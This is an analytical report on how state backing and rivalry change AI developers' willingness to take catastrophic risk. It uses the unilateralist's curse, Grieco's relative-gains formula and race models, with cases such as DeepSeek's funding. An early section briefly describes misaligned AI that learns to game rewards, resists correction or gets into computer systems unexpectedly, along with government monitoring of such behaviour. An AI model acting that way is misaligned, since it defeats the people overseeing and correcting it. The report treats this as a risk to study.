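# Government-backed AI developers and relative geopolitical payoffs

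## What changes when a state stands behind an AI developer

A government-backed AI developer is a company or laboratory that builds advanced AI and whose decisions a state shapes through money, ownership, contracts, direction or political support. The degree of backing ranges from very little, for a company that sells a ministry a few software licences, to a great deal, for a laboratory inside a state-owned firm. Unlike an ordinary investor, the state usually wants to stay ahead of a particular rival state. That aim can change how much risk seems worth taking with a technology that might harm everyone, including the country that built it.

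DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model made headlines worldwide in January 2025, shows how quickly a state can become tied to an AI developer. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, funded the company alone until April 2026, according to Exame's *Fundo estatal da China quer liderar rodada* (2026), published while the first outside investors were still negotiating. By the end of October, DeepSeek had raised money twice. State investors provided 2% of the first round and roughly 27% of the second, which raised 105.5 billion yuan (about $15.8 billion) from nearly 30 investors. These figures come from The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*, as relayed in Chinese by Eastmoney's *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光* (2026); DeepSeek has not published the amount. Company registration records confirm some of the investors, and Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors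 in New Fundraiser* (2026) found China Mobile and China Telecom, both state-owned phone companies, among those in the second round.

On paper, the state's investment gives it little control. The second-round investors together hold 17.3% of DeepSeek, according to Yicai Global, so the state's 27% share of that round amounts to slightly under 5% of the company. In the first round, investors had to put their money into an entity that Liang holds, give up their votes and lock in their shares for five years unless DeepSeek goes public sooner. But Eastmoney also reported one exception to those terms, the national AI investment fund, which had put in only 1 billion yuan.

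*How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reports that Liang has repeatedly told investors he remains committed to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work. A company with that aim has to keep deciding whether to train and release a stronger model. If one of those decisions leads to catastrophe, the damage will extend beyond DeepSeek's investors and China's border. Anything that makes going ahead more rewarding or cheaper, or that leaves the loss to somebody else, raises the level of risk at which Liang would hold back. The filings show only who paid, and there is no public evidence so far that state money has changed any such decision at DeepSeek.

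In this setting, researchers worry most about a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues aims its developers did not intend. Developers train modern systems by rewarding behaviour that scores well, and a system can learn to score well without learning what its developers wanted. This is a nuisance in a weak system, but a very capable one working for long stretches on real computer networks could resist correction, and its aims need not favour the country that trained it. US officials now treat this as a practical matter. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, six companies agreed to announce, by 31 December 2026, a process for putting in place internal controls that monitor their models' alignment, so that the models do not get into computer systems in unexpected ways. The government's AI task force, the Super Intelligence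 Force, had already told laboratories to report incidents and rogue behaviour, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). The task force is also responsible for keeping America in the lead, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026).

### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) showed in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that a dangerous system could come from a group in which everyone means well. In one of their examples, twenty nations can each cool the planet by spraying sulphate aerosols into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide against it, but one estimates that the benefits exceed the costs and goes ahead, and the temperature drops for everybody.

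Their model needs only a few ingredients. Each agent wants what is best for all. Each makes its own estimate of the project's value, and that estimate contains some random error. Any one of them can act without the others. Now suppose the project is in fact harmful, and write e for the chance that a given agent wrongly judges it worthwhile. The chance that a single agent gets it right is 1 − e, the chance that all N of them get it right is (1 − e)^N, and so the chance that at least one goes ahead is

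1 − (1 − e)^N

If five independent AI developers each have a 10% chance of proceeding wrongly, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%, even though none is more careless than it would be alone. The most optimistic developer decides for everyone, and the more developers there are, the more optimistic that developer tends to be.

The 41% figure assumes that the five developers' mistakes are independent. AI developers read the same papers and hire each other's staff, so their mistakes probably overlap. If all five always made the same mistake, the figure would be 10%. The figure for any real group is unknown but lies somewhere between the two.

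Bostrom and colleagues offer several remedies for this bias. The agents can pool their evidence before deciding. Each can require a higher estimate of the action's value before acting, since anyone alone in favour has reason to doubt their own judgement. They can also let a majority or a single member decide. Even a rule that the tallest person decides would remove the bias, they note, though they don't expect groups to adopt it.

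Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepted the argument but played down how often it applies in practice. A chemist who finds a promising drug molecule with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later stages of testing exist to catch the danger. Armstrong thought the curse mattered most where society has no such later stages: rare and extreme risks, poorly regulated fields and new technologies. He put future AI in all three categories.

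A government can stop a lone developer from acting rashly within its own country. This fails between countries because, as Bostrom and colleagues point out, the country most optimistic about a project is the most likely to permit it. They also warn that existing institutions may be biased, and a regulator whose government holds shares in the developer is an obvious example of one that might be.

### Equal estimates, unequal stakes

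In defining the unilateralist's curse, Bostrom and colleagues assume that a project has the same value whoever carries it out and that everyone is trying to judge that one common value. These assumptions do not fit government-backed developers, because officials in Washington and Beijing plainly care which country develops advanced AI first.

One of the paper's own historical cases already strains against the assumption. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium could sustain an explosive chain reaction, and at first he vowed to tell no one. Then war broke out. Thinking it likely that the Germans were working on a bomb, he confided in colleagues and so set off the British project. What had changed was who might get the weapon; his view of the physics was the same as before. (He later left the Manhattan Project, having concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.)

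To see what unequal stakes do, it helps to write the decision down for a single actor with no rival. Let p be the probability that advancing turns out safely. If it does, the actor gains V. If it does not, the whole world suffers a loss D, of which the actor counts a share s, somewhere between 0 and 1. Advancing costs K either way, and waiting gives zero. The actor should go ahead when

pV − (1 − p)sD − K > 0

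Multiplying out and collecting the terms with p on one side gives p(V + sD) > K + sD. So the threshold for proceeding, the lowest probability of a safe outcome at which the actor would still press ahead, is

p* = (K + sD) / (V + sD)

With V = 10, D = 100 and K = 0, an actor that counts the whole loss (s = 1) has a threshold of 100/110, so it needs to be about 91% sure before going ahead. If it counts only a tenth of the loss (s = 0.1), the threshold falls to 10/20, or 50%. The rule and the numbers are this report's own illustration, not estimates of actual gains or losses.

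If K is as large as V, the threshold reaches 1 and the actor never proceeds. Below that point, a larger gain lowers the threshold, and a larger cost or counted loss raises it. Because s and D appear only as a product, an actor that counts a tenth of a loss of 1,000 behaves exactly like one that counts all of a loss of 100. An outsider who sees a developer proceed therefore cannot tell whether its managers ignore other people's losses or think the danger is small, though the two cases call for quite different responses.

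One objection to treating 0.91 as the right threshold is that V counts only the actor's own gain, while safe advanced AI might benefit many other people. If the gain to the whole world were 50 instead of 10, an impartial planner would accept a threshold of 100/150, or about 0.67. By that standard, a developer that counted every loss but only its own gains would be too cautious. A low threshold therefore doesn't prove selfishness, although a developer with a threshold of 0.50 would still be well below the planner's in this example.

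Combining the two effects in one example shows how this one differs from the unilateralist's curse. Suppose the true probability of a safe outcome is 0.8, and five developers each estimate it with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 0.1. With V, D and K as above, and every developer counting the whole loss, nobody should advance, but the curse creates about a 52% chance that at least one does. If the five pool their estimates and act on the average, that chance drops below 1%.

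If one of these developers is replaced by one that counts only a tenth of the loss, the chance that somebody advances rises above 99%. The new developer goes ahead on any estimate above 0.50, so its estimate would have to be three standard deviations too low for it to hold back. Pooling the evidence does almost nothing, because this developer agrees with the others that the odds are about 0.8 and finds them good enough. Sharing more safety research between the developers would not fix that. Someone would have to change the developer's stakes or take the decision away from it.

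The calculation so far leaves out the rival. A decision-maker who expects a rival to advance anyway will not assign waiting a value of zero, which changes the calculation again.

### The kinds of state tie

State backing takes several forms, and they do not all act on the same term. The plainest is ownership, where the state controls the developer and can replace its managers. Equity is a shareholding that falls short of control, and its conditions vary widely. The US government agreed to pay $8.9 billion for nearly 10% of the chipmaker Intel, with an option on another 5% if Intel loses majority control of its chip factories, according to SAN's *The government may become a part-owner of OpenAI*. At U.S. Steel it took a "golden share", which carries no ordinary equity but lets the government veto decisions such as plant closures. With a golden share in an AI laboratory, officials could block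 a release. OpenAI has discussed giving the government a 5% stake, according to Ziady (2026), *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake*.

Grants give a developer money without giving the state shares or votes. Procurement makes the state a customer, sometimes a demanding one. In June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum ordering the national security agencies to adopt AI faster and adapt the best commercial systems, while ensuring that what they field is "robust, steerable, controllable", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). New Kerala (2026) reported that the memorandum also promises the agencies more secure computing infrastructure. A state can also tie itself to a developer by supplying computing, power or land that the developer would otherwise have to buy.

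Legal direction covers orders, export controls, required tests and reporting duties. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI in talks with US govt for 5% stake*, the Trump administration ordered Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, to cut off foreigners' access to its most advanced systems, then lifted the suspension after the company gave assurances about fixes.

A government can champion AI developers politically while spending almost nothing. In an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Trump credited American leadership partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". Under President Biden, Brainard (2024), in *Statement from National Economic Advisor Lael Brainard*, had already called keeping the US lead in the most advanced models vital to national security.

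| Kind of tie | What the state brings | Terms it may change |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Control of the developer | V, K and s, in either direction |
| Equity | Capital, sometimes votes or a veto | K down; s up if officials use their votes to protect the public |
| Grants | Money without shares | K down |
| Procurement | Sales, with conditions | V up; K up where the contract demands safeguards |
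| Infrastructure | Computing, power, land, protection | K down |
| Legal direction | Orders, tests, duties to report | K up through delay, down where officials waive rules; s up through penalties |
| Political championing | Status and protection | V up, including the gain from beating a rival; s down if the developer expects a rescue |

The table covers only the threshold. A required safety test may also raise p itself by catching a fault before release, which would let a developer proceed sooner without being any less careful.

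DeepSeek's new state backing affects several rows. The money lowers K. Companies backed by China's main state chip fund have tended to gain state-aligned customers and regulatory protection, according to Exame, and if the same holds for DeepSeek's state investors, V goes up. But Rzeczpospolita's *Pekin pompuje miliardy w AI. Powstaje nowy technologiczny czempion* raised the possibility that a state investor would make DeepSeek more guarded about sharing its models and technical papers, which have earned it much of its following abroad. That could lower V. The effect on s is harder to guess. A government answers for far more people than a founder does, so Liang might have to count more of the loss, provided that the officials who hold the shares see it as theirs.

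## Absolute and relative gains from leading in AI

An absolute gain is what an actor gets from a deal or project, regardless of what others get. A relative gain is what it gets compared with a rival. If AI added $100 billion a year to the American economy and $150 billion to the Chinese one, both countries would gain in absolute terms, but the United States would lose $50 billion a year relative to China. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, scholars of international relations debated how much governments care about such gaps, mostly in the context of trade and alliances.

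For an AI developer with a state behind it, the argument bears on what waiting costs. The threshold for proceeding worked out earlier gave waiting a value of zero, as if nobody else were building advanced AI. To bring in a rival, let q be the believed chance that the rival advances if the actor waits, and let R be the loss the actor suffers if the rival gets there first and safely. (A rival's attempt could also end in a catastrophe that hits everyone. Assume for now that it would go well.) Waiting is then worth −qR, and the actor should go ahead when

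pV − (1 − p)sD − K > −qR

which puts the threshold at

p* = (K + sD − qR) / (V + sD)

The new term lowers the threshold. With V = 10, D = 100, K = 0 and s = 1, the actor needed to be 91% sure of a safe outcome before going ahead. If there is also a 50% chance that a rival advances (q = 0.5) and a loss of 40 if it does (R = 40), the actor needs to be only 80/110, or about 73%, sure. If qR grew larger than K + sD, the threshold would drop to zero and the actor would go ahead however unlikely a safe outcome was. The decision therefore depends heavily on how large R is, and on whether a rival's success counts as a loss at all when the rival does no direct harm.

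### Grieco's utility function

The concern with relative gains comes from realism, a school of thought that Kenneth Waltz gave its modern form in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). No authority above states can stop them from attacking each other or make them keep their promises, so each has to look after its own survival. Waltz concluded that an insecure state offered a deal that benefits both sides has to ask which side will gain more, because its partner may use a larger share to do harm later.

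Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, argued against the neoliberal institutionalists, who accepted that the lack of a world authority hinders cooperation but thought international institutions could help states cooperate anyway. In passages that Lieshout (1992) quotes at length in *Neo-institutional realism*, Grieco calls states "defensive positionalists", whose basic aim in any relationship is to stop others from improving their relative capabilities. Such a state will refuse or leave an arrangement if it expects its partners to gain more, even if that means giving up a large absolute gain.

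Grieco also wrote the idea as a utility function:

U = V − k(W − V)

In this formula, V is the state's own payoff from an arrangement and W is its partner's, so V has a wider meaning here than the gain from advancing safely. The coefficient k measures how sensitive the state is to the gap between the two payoffs. The state's utility falls when its partner's payoff is larger than its own and rises when it is smaller. Grieco thought k was always above zero, even between allies.

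Lieshout applied the formula to a deal that would give a state 25 units and its partner 60. With k at 0.7, the state's utility is 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, which is above zero, so the state should sign even though its partner gains more than twice as much. Under Grieco's verbal rule, it should refuse. The formula leads to refusal only when k exceeds 25/35, or about 0.71. Lieshout took this mismatch as a flaw in the formula, but it is at least as much a flaw in the verbal rule, since governments do sign deals that help the other side more. For AI, the formula is more useful because it treats concern about relative gains as a matter of degree.

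Lieshout's other, more damaging objection is that Grieco compared the deal with nothing, when a state should compare it with what will happen if there is no deal. A state facing destruction by an enemy will join an ally who gets far more from the alliance than it does. In the game of Chicken, where two drivers speed towards each other, a driver will swerve and accept the humiliation if the alternative is a crash. Similarly, an agreement that modestly favoured Washington or Beijing would still look good to the other if both governments believed that unrestrained AI development would probably end in disaster, but it would be difficult to get both to believe this.

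Grieco was writing about trade and had no reason to apply the formula to catastrophes. Suppose a catastrophe would mean a loss of 50 for each of two rivals. The gap between them is zero, so each has a utility of −50 whatever the value of k. If instead one rival gets first to a prize worth 10 and the other gets nothing, the winner's utility is 10 + 10k and the loser's is −10k. A higher k, meaning a greater weight on relative gains, therefore makes winning more attractive and losing more painful but does not change how bad the shared catastrophe is.

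The table shows how this affects the threshold, assuming that K is 0, q is 0.5, and each state counts only its own half of a world loss of 100 (s = 0.5).

| Weight on relative gains (k) | V, value of getting there first | R, loss if the rival does | sD, counted loss from catastrophe | Threshold p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 50 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 20 | 10 | 50 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 30 | 20 | 50 | 0.50 |
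| 3 | 40 | 30 | 50 | 0.39 |

In the table, the states with k = 0 and k = 3 both count the catastrophe as a loss of 50 and have the same information about how likely it is. The state with k = 3 accepts a higher risk of it only because it has more to gain from beating its rival and more to lose from falling behind.

The formula gives a strange answer for some catastrophes. If a catastrophe has a payoff of −40 for the state and −60 for its rival, then at k = 2 the state's utility is −40 + 2 × 20 = 0, and it should be indifferent between the catastrophe and nothing happening. Hardly any government would reason that way about its own cities. So k can't be the same for every kind of payoff, and it would be useful to know what makes it rise and fall.

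### A game that changes type

The same weight can change the kind of situation two states are in. Suppose each can either hold back from building a dangerous new system or press ahead. If both hold back, each gets 4. If both press ahead, each gets 2. If only one presses ahead, it gets 3 and the other gets 1. Measured in absolute gains, this is a trust dilemma, in which each state does better to hold back if the other does (4 rather than 3) and to press ahead if the other does (2 rather than 1). Game theorists also call it a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone.

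Under Grieco's formula, these payoffs don't change when both sides do the same thing, because there is no gap between their payoffs. If only one side races, its payoff becomes 3 + 2k and the other side's becomes 1 − 2k.

| k | Both hold back | Press ahead alone | Hold back alone | Both press ahead | Type of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | Trust dilemma |
| 0.25 | 4 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 2 | Trust dilemma |
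| 0.5 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 2 | On the border |
| 1 | 4 | 5 | −1 | 2 | Prisoner's dilemma |

When k is above 0.5, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint to a race between them. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and reassurance cannot solve it in a single round, because a state that was certain of its rival's restraint would still do better by racing.

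Concern about the gap makes restraint harder to sustain well before it changes the type of game. At k = 0, a state should hold back if it thinks there is at least a 50% chance that the other will. In this game the required confidence is (1 + 2k)/2, so it rises to 75% at k = 0.25. Two governments with fairly mild worries about the gap could both want an agreement but turn it down because each was only 60% sure that the other would hold back.

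The numbers also depend on what mutual restraint is worth. If holding back together were worth 8 to each side instead of 4, because it removed a danger that both feared, k would have to exceed 2.5 before the game became a prisoner's dilemma. Snidal (1991) reached a similar general result in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*. He found that the pursuit of relative gains does impede cooperation between two states, and that it gives realists a good reason to describe world politics as a prisoner's dilemma. But relative gains matter much less when the absolute payoffs don't already form a prisoner's dilemma.

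### More than two states

Snidal also found that the effect weakens further when there are more than two competitors. For example, suppose states A and B can make a deal that gives A 4 and B 5. If they are the only two states, A falls behind by 1. Now add a state C, which gets nothing from the deal, and let A compare itself with the average of the other two. That average is 2.5, so the same deal puts A ahead by 1.5. If A refuses, B may make the deal with C instead, leaving A behind both of them.

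He concluded that relative gains cannot justify the realists' general case against cooperation, though they may affect cooperation when a few states dominate. Advanced AI is close to that situation, since the contest to build the strongest systems is mainly between the United States and China.

The presence of other states may not make it much easier to agree to hold back. Snidal's result is reassuring about deals that create something to share, because outsiders miss out. But outsiders gain from a pact to hold back, because they can carry on while the members wait. If the United States and China stopped work on a class of systems for two years, a third country with enough chips could use the time to catch up with both. More competitors therefore make it easier to agree on joint research and harder to agree on a joint pause, unless the two leaders control something the others need.

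### Powell's condition

Grieco treated the concern about gaps as part of states' preferences. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, traced it to the constraints states face, above all whether one state can use force against the other. States that want only absolute gains can still act as if they cared about rank, because a state that falls behind may later lose what it has.

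In a simplified version with invented numbers, two states have 50 units of wealth each. If they fight, the winner takes all 100 units, and each side loses c units from fighting. When each has a 50% chance of winning, fighting leaves a state with 50 − c units on average, which is less than it already has, so neither attacks. If a technical advance raises one state's chance of winning to 70%, its average payoff from fighting rises to 70 − c, which is more than 50 whenever c is below 20.

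When c is 10, the stronger state expects 60 from a war and the weaker one expects 20. The weaker state might buy peace, but it would have to hand over at least 10 units to satisfy its rival, and it would rather fight than hand over more than 30. It therefore loses between 10 and 30 units by falling behind, and R is that loss. If c is 60, as it might be if the loser could retaliate with nuclear weapons, even certain victory would be worth only 40 to the stronger state, less than the 50 it already has. It has no reason to attack, so the weaker state has nothing to fear from the gap. R is then zero, although both states' preferences are the same as before.

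*'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*, a political scientist's essay on this debate, compares Powell's approach to the way economists treat firms. Economists assume that a firm maximises profit whether it has a monopoly or a hundred competitors, and they explain differences in its behaviour by the market it is in. On the same view, a state's security explains how much it worries about gaps. That would account for the trouble with a fixed k. With the same values, the United States can watch Norway grow richer without alarm and still mind very much if China does.

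Powell's argument implies that a rival's lead in AI should lower the threshold for proceeding only as far as the rival could turn that lead against the side that is behind. A state loses far less by breaking into a rival's computer networks than by fighting a war, and it gains far less, so a lead in AI could be worth using for theft or sabotage even where it would be useless for conquest. Between nuclear powers, R could therefore be above zero but still quite small. Justifying a very large R requires arguing that AI would change the outcome of a major war or remove the need to fight one.

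### Would an AI lead be decisive?

Many people in Washington argue that whoever first reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI) will win a "decisive strategic advantage", a durable and perhaps permanent lead that reshapes the balance of power. Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* (2026) describes this as the prevailing belief there. Graylin, a fellow at the Asia Society who has spent 35 years helping American companies build technology businesses in China, thinks it is mistaken.

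There is a case for the belief, though. An ordinary technical lead shrinks as competitors copy the leader. But if AI systems came to do most of the work of improving AI, a country a few months ahead might pull further ahead each month. It could then put the equivalent of many thousands of skilled researchers to work on finding the other side's submarines, breaking into its command networks or shooting down its missiles. In Powell's terms, AI would raise the leader's chance of winning and lower its cost of fighting. The leader would need only a period in which the rival could neither catch up nor hit back, and losing the lead afterwards would not undo the result.

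Someone who accepts this will give R an enormous value. If R is 100, as large as the catastrophe itself, and the rival is 90% likely to advance, the threshold with s = 1 drops from 0.91 to 10/110, or 0.09. An actor that counts all of the world's loss would then press ahead even with a 91% chance of disaster. The rule is simplified and nobody defends that number, but the example shows how completely a belief in decisive advantage can cancel out concern about safety.

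The political scientist James Fearon disputes the military part of the argument in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), a collection commissioned by RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. He doesn't expect AGI to enable a first strike that destroys all of a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons, or a perfect defence against them. The attacker could never rehearse such a complicated operation under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, randomise its movements, disconnect its systems from outside networks or find other ways to deliver a warhead. Even a state with a massive AI-driven lead in wealth and conventional arms could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival, so c stays high.

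Fearon worries more that AGI will help individuals and small groups make biological, chemical and radiological weapons, or wear down a society through mass subversion. These dangers threaten the country that gets AGI first as well as its rival, and they belong under D in the decision rule. If he is right, governments that race out of fear of each other are putting too much weight on R and too little on D.

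His argument is strongest for the United States and China, which both have nuclear weapons that can survive an attack. It applies much less to a country without them, such as Japan or Germany, unless an ally's promise to defend that country holds. It also has little bearing on pressure short of war.

Another contributor, Karl Mueller, points out that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI. A government might attack a rival's AI programme because it feared the rival was about to gain a disarming first strike, even if such a strike were impossible. Miles Brundage similarly warns that a state in this position could feel an "imperative to strike first". Decisions therefore depend on the decision-maker's own estimate of R. Fearon's analysis of the weapons could be correct and still not reassure anyone who hasn't read it or doesn't trust it.

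Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI arrives, when states have to guess at each other's abilities and intentions. She suggests that a faster and more transparent race might be safer because it would give everyone a shared picture of the risks. Brundage thinks speed itself is the problem because competitors under pressure neglect safety and security, as he says companies already do. In terms of the rule, Kreps hopes to correct mistaken estimates of q and R, while Brundage expects p to fall. Kreps's proposal needs rivals to be open when each has most to hide, which seems the weaker part of her case. A fast but secret race would have the problems Brundage describes without giving states a shared picture of the risks.

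Secrecy is particularly hard to avoid with AI because the same system may have both civilian and military uses. In the same collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose that leading states and companies agree on ways to tell military systems from civilian ones, such as special hardware or verifiable watermarks. If this worked, a government could accept a rival's progress in civilian AI without treating it as a threat. At present it has to assume that an unknown share of every advance could go into weapons.

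### A finish line or many races

Graylin argues from a commercial perspective that no country can gain a decisive advantage by crossing a single threshold, because AI keeps developing along many lines at once and competitors copy what works. He notes that the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years. Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre had already counted five separate AI races between the United States and China in a 2025 article for *Foreign Affairs*, and Kahl later questioned the idea of a single finish line in *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026).

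The nuclear comparison is weaker than it looks, because a lead doesn't have to be permanent to be dangerous, and four years was a long time to be the only country with the bomb. The American monopoly was of limited use because the United States had few bombs at first and many reasons not to use them on a former ally. Graylin does address the danger of a temporary lead. He says Washington's advantage could disappear within weeks or months unless it were willing to use an untested superintelligence in an all-out surprise attack, which would bring devastating retaliation.

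He adds that armed forces can't use a new model as soon as it is released. American certification for national security work can take more than a year, and reports suggest that planners of the recent military operations against Iran used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then 20 months old. If so, a lead of two or three months at the frontier would give no advantage on the battlefield, because both sides would be using models released before the lead opened. This is good evidence about peacetime habits, but a government that believed it had a decisive weapon for a few months would probably find a way around its certification process.

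Advocates of diffusion, the spread of AI through ordinary work, go further and argue that advantage comes less from having the best model than from using good ones widely. Chinese companies' models are already widely used. ByteDance's Doubao chatbot has passed 100 million daily users, according to Graylin, and people have downloaded Alibaba's openly released Qwen models more than 700 million times and built over 180,000 other models from them. If diffusion matters most, V comes mostly from years of adoption, and rushing one dangerous training run would add little to it.

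Relative gains still matter on this view. A country that spread AI through its factories faster than its rival would also grow faster, and could in time afford a larger military. But such a gap takes years to open and everyone can see it happening, so the country falling behind has time to respond without risking an unsafe system.

Graylin also bases his proposals on game theory. He says Washington wrongly treats the contest as a prisoner's dilemma played once by players who can't communicate. The two countries actually watch and respond to each other over many rounds, so it makes sense to cooperate first and then copy what the other side does. He thinks the commercial contest resembles a repeated stag hunt and the national security contest a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

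This reasoning only works if the game continues. The essay on absolute and relative gains uses a comparison to the mafia to show that if one player can eliminate the other, there is no second round in which to punish cheating. People who believe in decisive advantage expect the winner to end the game, so Graylin can't use repeated play as a separate argument against them. He first has to persuade them that such a victory isn't possible. If he does, repetition helps his case a lot.

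His stag hunt has a further problem. He makes superintelligence the stag and everyday uses of AI the hares, and says the United States is hunting the stag alone. In the original game, a lone hunter can't catch the stag, but a lone country may well be able to build a very powerful system. It can't ensure on its own that the other country doesn't build an unsafe one, so restraint is a better candidate for the stag, as in the game worked out above.

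### How far ahead the United States is

Graylin puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at two to three months, down from an earlier estimate of 12 to 14 months, and says it shrank while Washington was tightening chip export controls. He names no source for either figure, so they are best taken as an informed observer's impression from the spring of 2026. He also says the Chinese models launched around the Lunar New Year came within a few percent of the leading American ones at about a tenth of the price. In April, four of the six most used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models, were Chinese. Usage depends heavily on price, though, so it is weak evidence of which country has the most capable system.

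Scores from September 2026 suggest a clearer American lead, at least over Chinese models that anyone can download. Artificial Analysis, which tests and ranks models, gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 58 on its Intelligence Index (*Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)*, 2026). Xiaomi claimed 46.3 for its MiMo-V2.6-Pro, ahead of the other open models it compared (SiliconANGLE, *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family*, 2026). Converting the gap of nearly 12 points into months would require knowing how fast each side is improving, and neither comparison covers unreleased systems.

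If Graylin is roughly right, the narrow gap has two opposing effects on the threshold. It raises q, because a rival two months behind is much more likely than one a year behind to get there first during a pause. It may also lower R, because if competitors can close a gap that quickly, whoever gets there first may not stay ahead for long.

With the earlier numbers (V = 10, D = 100, K = 0 and s = 1), if a wide gap means that q is 0.1 and R is 40, the threshold is 96/110, or 0.87. If the gap narrows so that q rises to 0.6 while R stays at 40, the threshold falls to 76/110, or 0.69. But if the narrowing also shows that leads don't last, so that R drops to 10 while q is 0.6, the threshold is 94/110, or about 0.85, close to the original 0.87.

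So the same measurement can support opposite policies. A two-month gap should frighten someone who believes in decisive advantage, since either side might gain it, but reassure someone who thinks every advantage erodes. Graylin gives some evidence of erosion. Outsiders reportedly gained access to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusually strong hacking abilities, soon after its announcement, and OpenAI's publicly available GPT-5.5 was matching it on new cybersecurity tests. The spread of a capability reduces R but not D, since a dangerous capability is still dangerous after it spreads, and possibly more so.

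The size of the lead also limits how long the leader can pause. An American developer with a one-year lead could spend six months on safety work and still be ahead at the end, but one with a two-month lead couldn't. Better measurements of the lead would help, because a government that underestimates it will think some precautions would put it behind when they wouldn't.

A shrinking lead may also encourage risk-taking for a psychological reason. Lieshout assumes in his model that states are generally cautious when they stand to gain and willing to gamble when they stand to lose. A country used to being first may see second place as a loss, and accept odds it would have refused while it was catching up. If so, the leader is least likely to be careful when its advantage is nearly gone.

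### Companies without a state sponsor

Companies also compare themselves with rivals, whether or not a government backs them. No state controls Anthropic, for example, although the American military has reportedly used its models and the government can restrict its sales. Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, used to include a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The version that took effect in February 2026 dropped that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

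In the decision rule, the pause depends on q. With a significant lead, a competitor is unlikely to get there first while Anthropic waits, so qR is small and the threshold stays close to what it would be with no rival. Without a significant lead, qR is large and the threshold falls. The model under development may be equally dangerous in both cases.

This position can also be defended without appealing to profit. If a careful developer stops and a careless one takes its place at the frontier, the world may be no safer, and the careful developer will have lost its influence over how the technology turns out. R would then include harm to other people. The argument is sound for a developer that really is more careful than its competitors, but any developer can make it, including one that is wrong about itself. If all the developers in a group make it, none of them will ever pause, however close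 together they are. Making a pause conditional on competitors pausing too would have addressed the same worry without giving up on restraint.

Losing means different things to a company and a state. A company may lose its customers, its best staff and eventually its business, which is serious for its founders but limited. A state that believes in decisive advantage fears for its independence. When such a state takes over directing a developer, it may replace the company's R with its own much larger one and lower the threshold. State direction can also have the opposite effect, because a start-up about to run out of money has a lot to fear from being second, while a nuclear-armed state that agrees with Fearon has rather little.

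A government's rivals also differ from a company's. Graylin describes Chinese AI companies as fighting mainly each other, often just to survive, and American companies compete with each other too. DeepSeek cares a great deal whether Alibaba releases a better model first, but an official in Beijing who wants China to lead may hardly care. A government with that goal has less reason than either company to hurry because of their rivalry, and could slow both down together, as long as it doesn't think an American company would use the time to overtake them.

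## Models of a race in which a catastrophe would hit both sides

The rule so far assumes that a rival's AI is safe, so the only risk of waiting is coming second. But a rival that finishes first could also lose control of its AI, and a catastrophe that began in Shanghai would reach California. Waiting therefore protects an actor less than the rule implies.

Suppose that both sides have the same chance p of a safe outcome, that advancing costs nothing (K = 0), and that an actor who goes ahead does so early enough to pre-empt the rival. Going ahead is worth pV − (1 − p)sD, as before. If the actor waits, there is a chance of 1 − q that the rival holds back too and nothing happens. If the rival advances, the actor loses R when the rival's system is safe and its counted share of the catastrophe when it isn't. Waiting is therefore worth

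−q[pR + (1 − p)sD]

and setting the two values equal gives the threshold

p* = sD(1 − q) / (V + qR + sD(1 − q))

With V = 10, D = 100 and s = 1, the thresholds are:

| Chance that the rival advances (q) | Threshold if R = 10 | Threshold if R = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

The catastrophe enters the formula only as sD(1 − q), because an actor counts against its own advance only the catastrophes that its rival would not have risked anyway. This term shrinks as the rival becomes more certain to advance. At q = 1 it is zero, so a developer's decision is the same whether it counts every death in the world or none. This remains true when a cost K is added, since the threshold at q = 1 is then K/(V + R), which contains neither s nor D.

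### Cutting corners to stay ahead

The rule treats p as fixed, but developers partly choose it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) presents an early formal model of that choice. Each team has a fixed ability and picks a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its AI turns out safe. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest ability minus safety wins. A team gets 1 for winning safely and 0 if the winner's AI causes a disaster. If another team wins safely, it gets 1 minus the "enmity" between them, so a rival's safe win is as good as its own when enmity is 0 and as bad as a disaster when enmity is 1.

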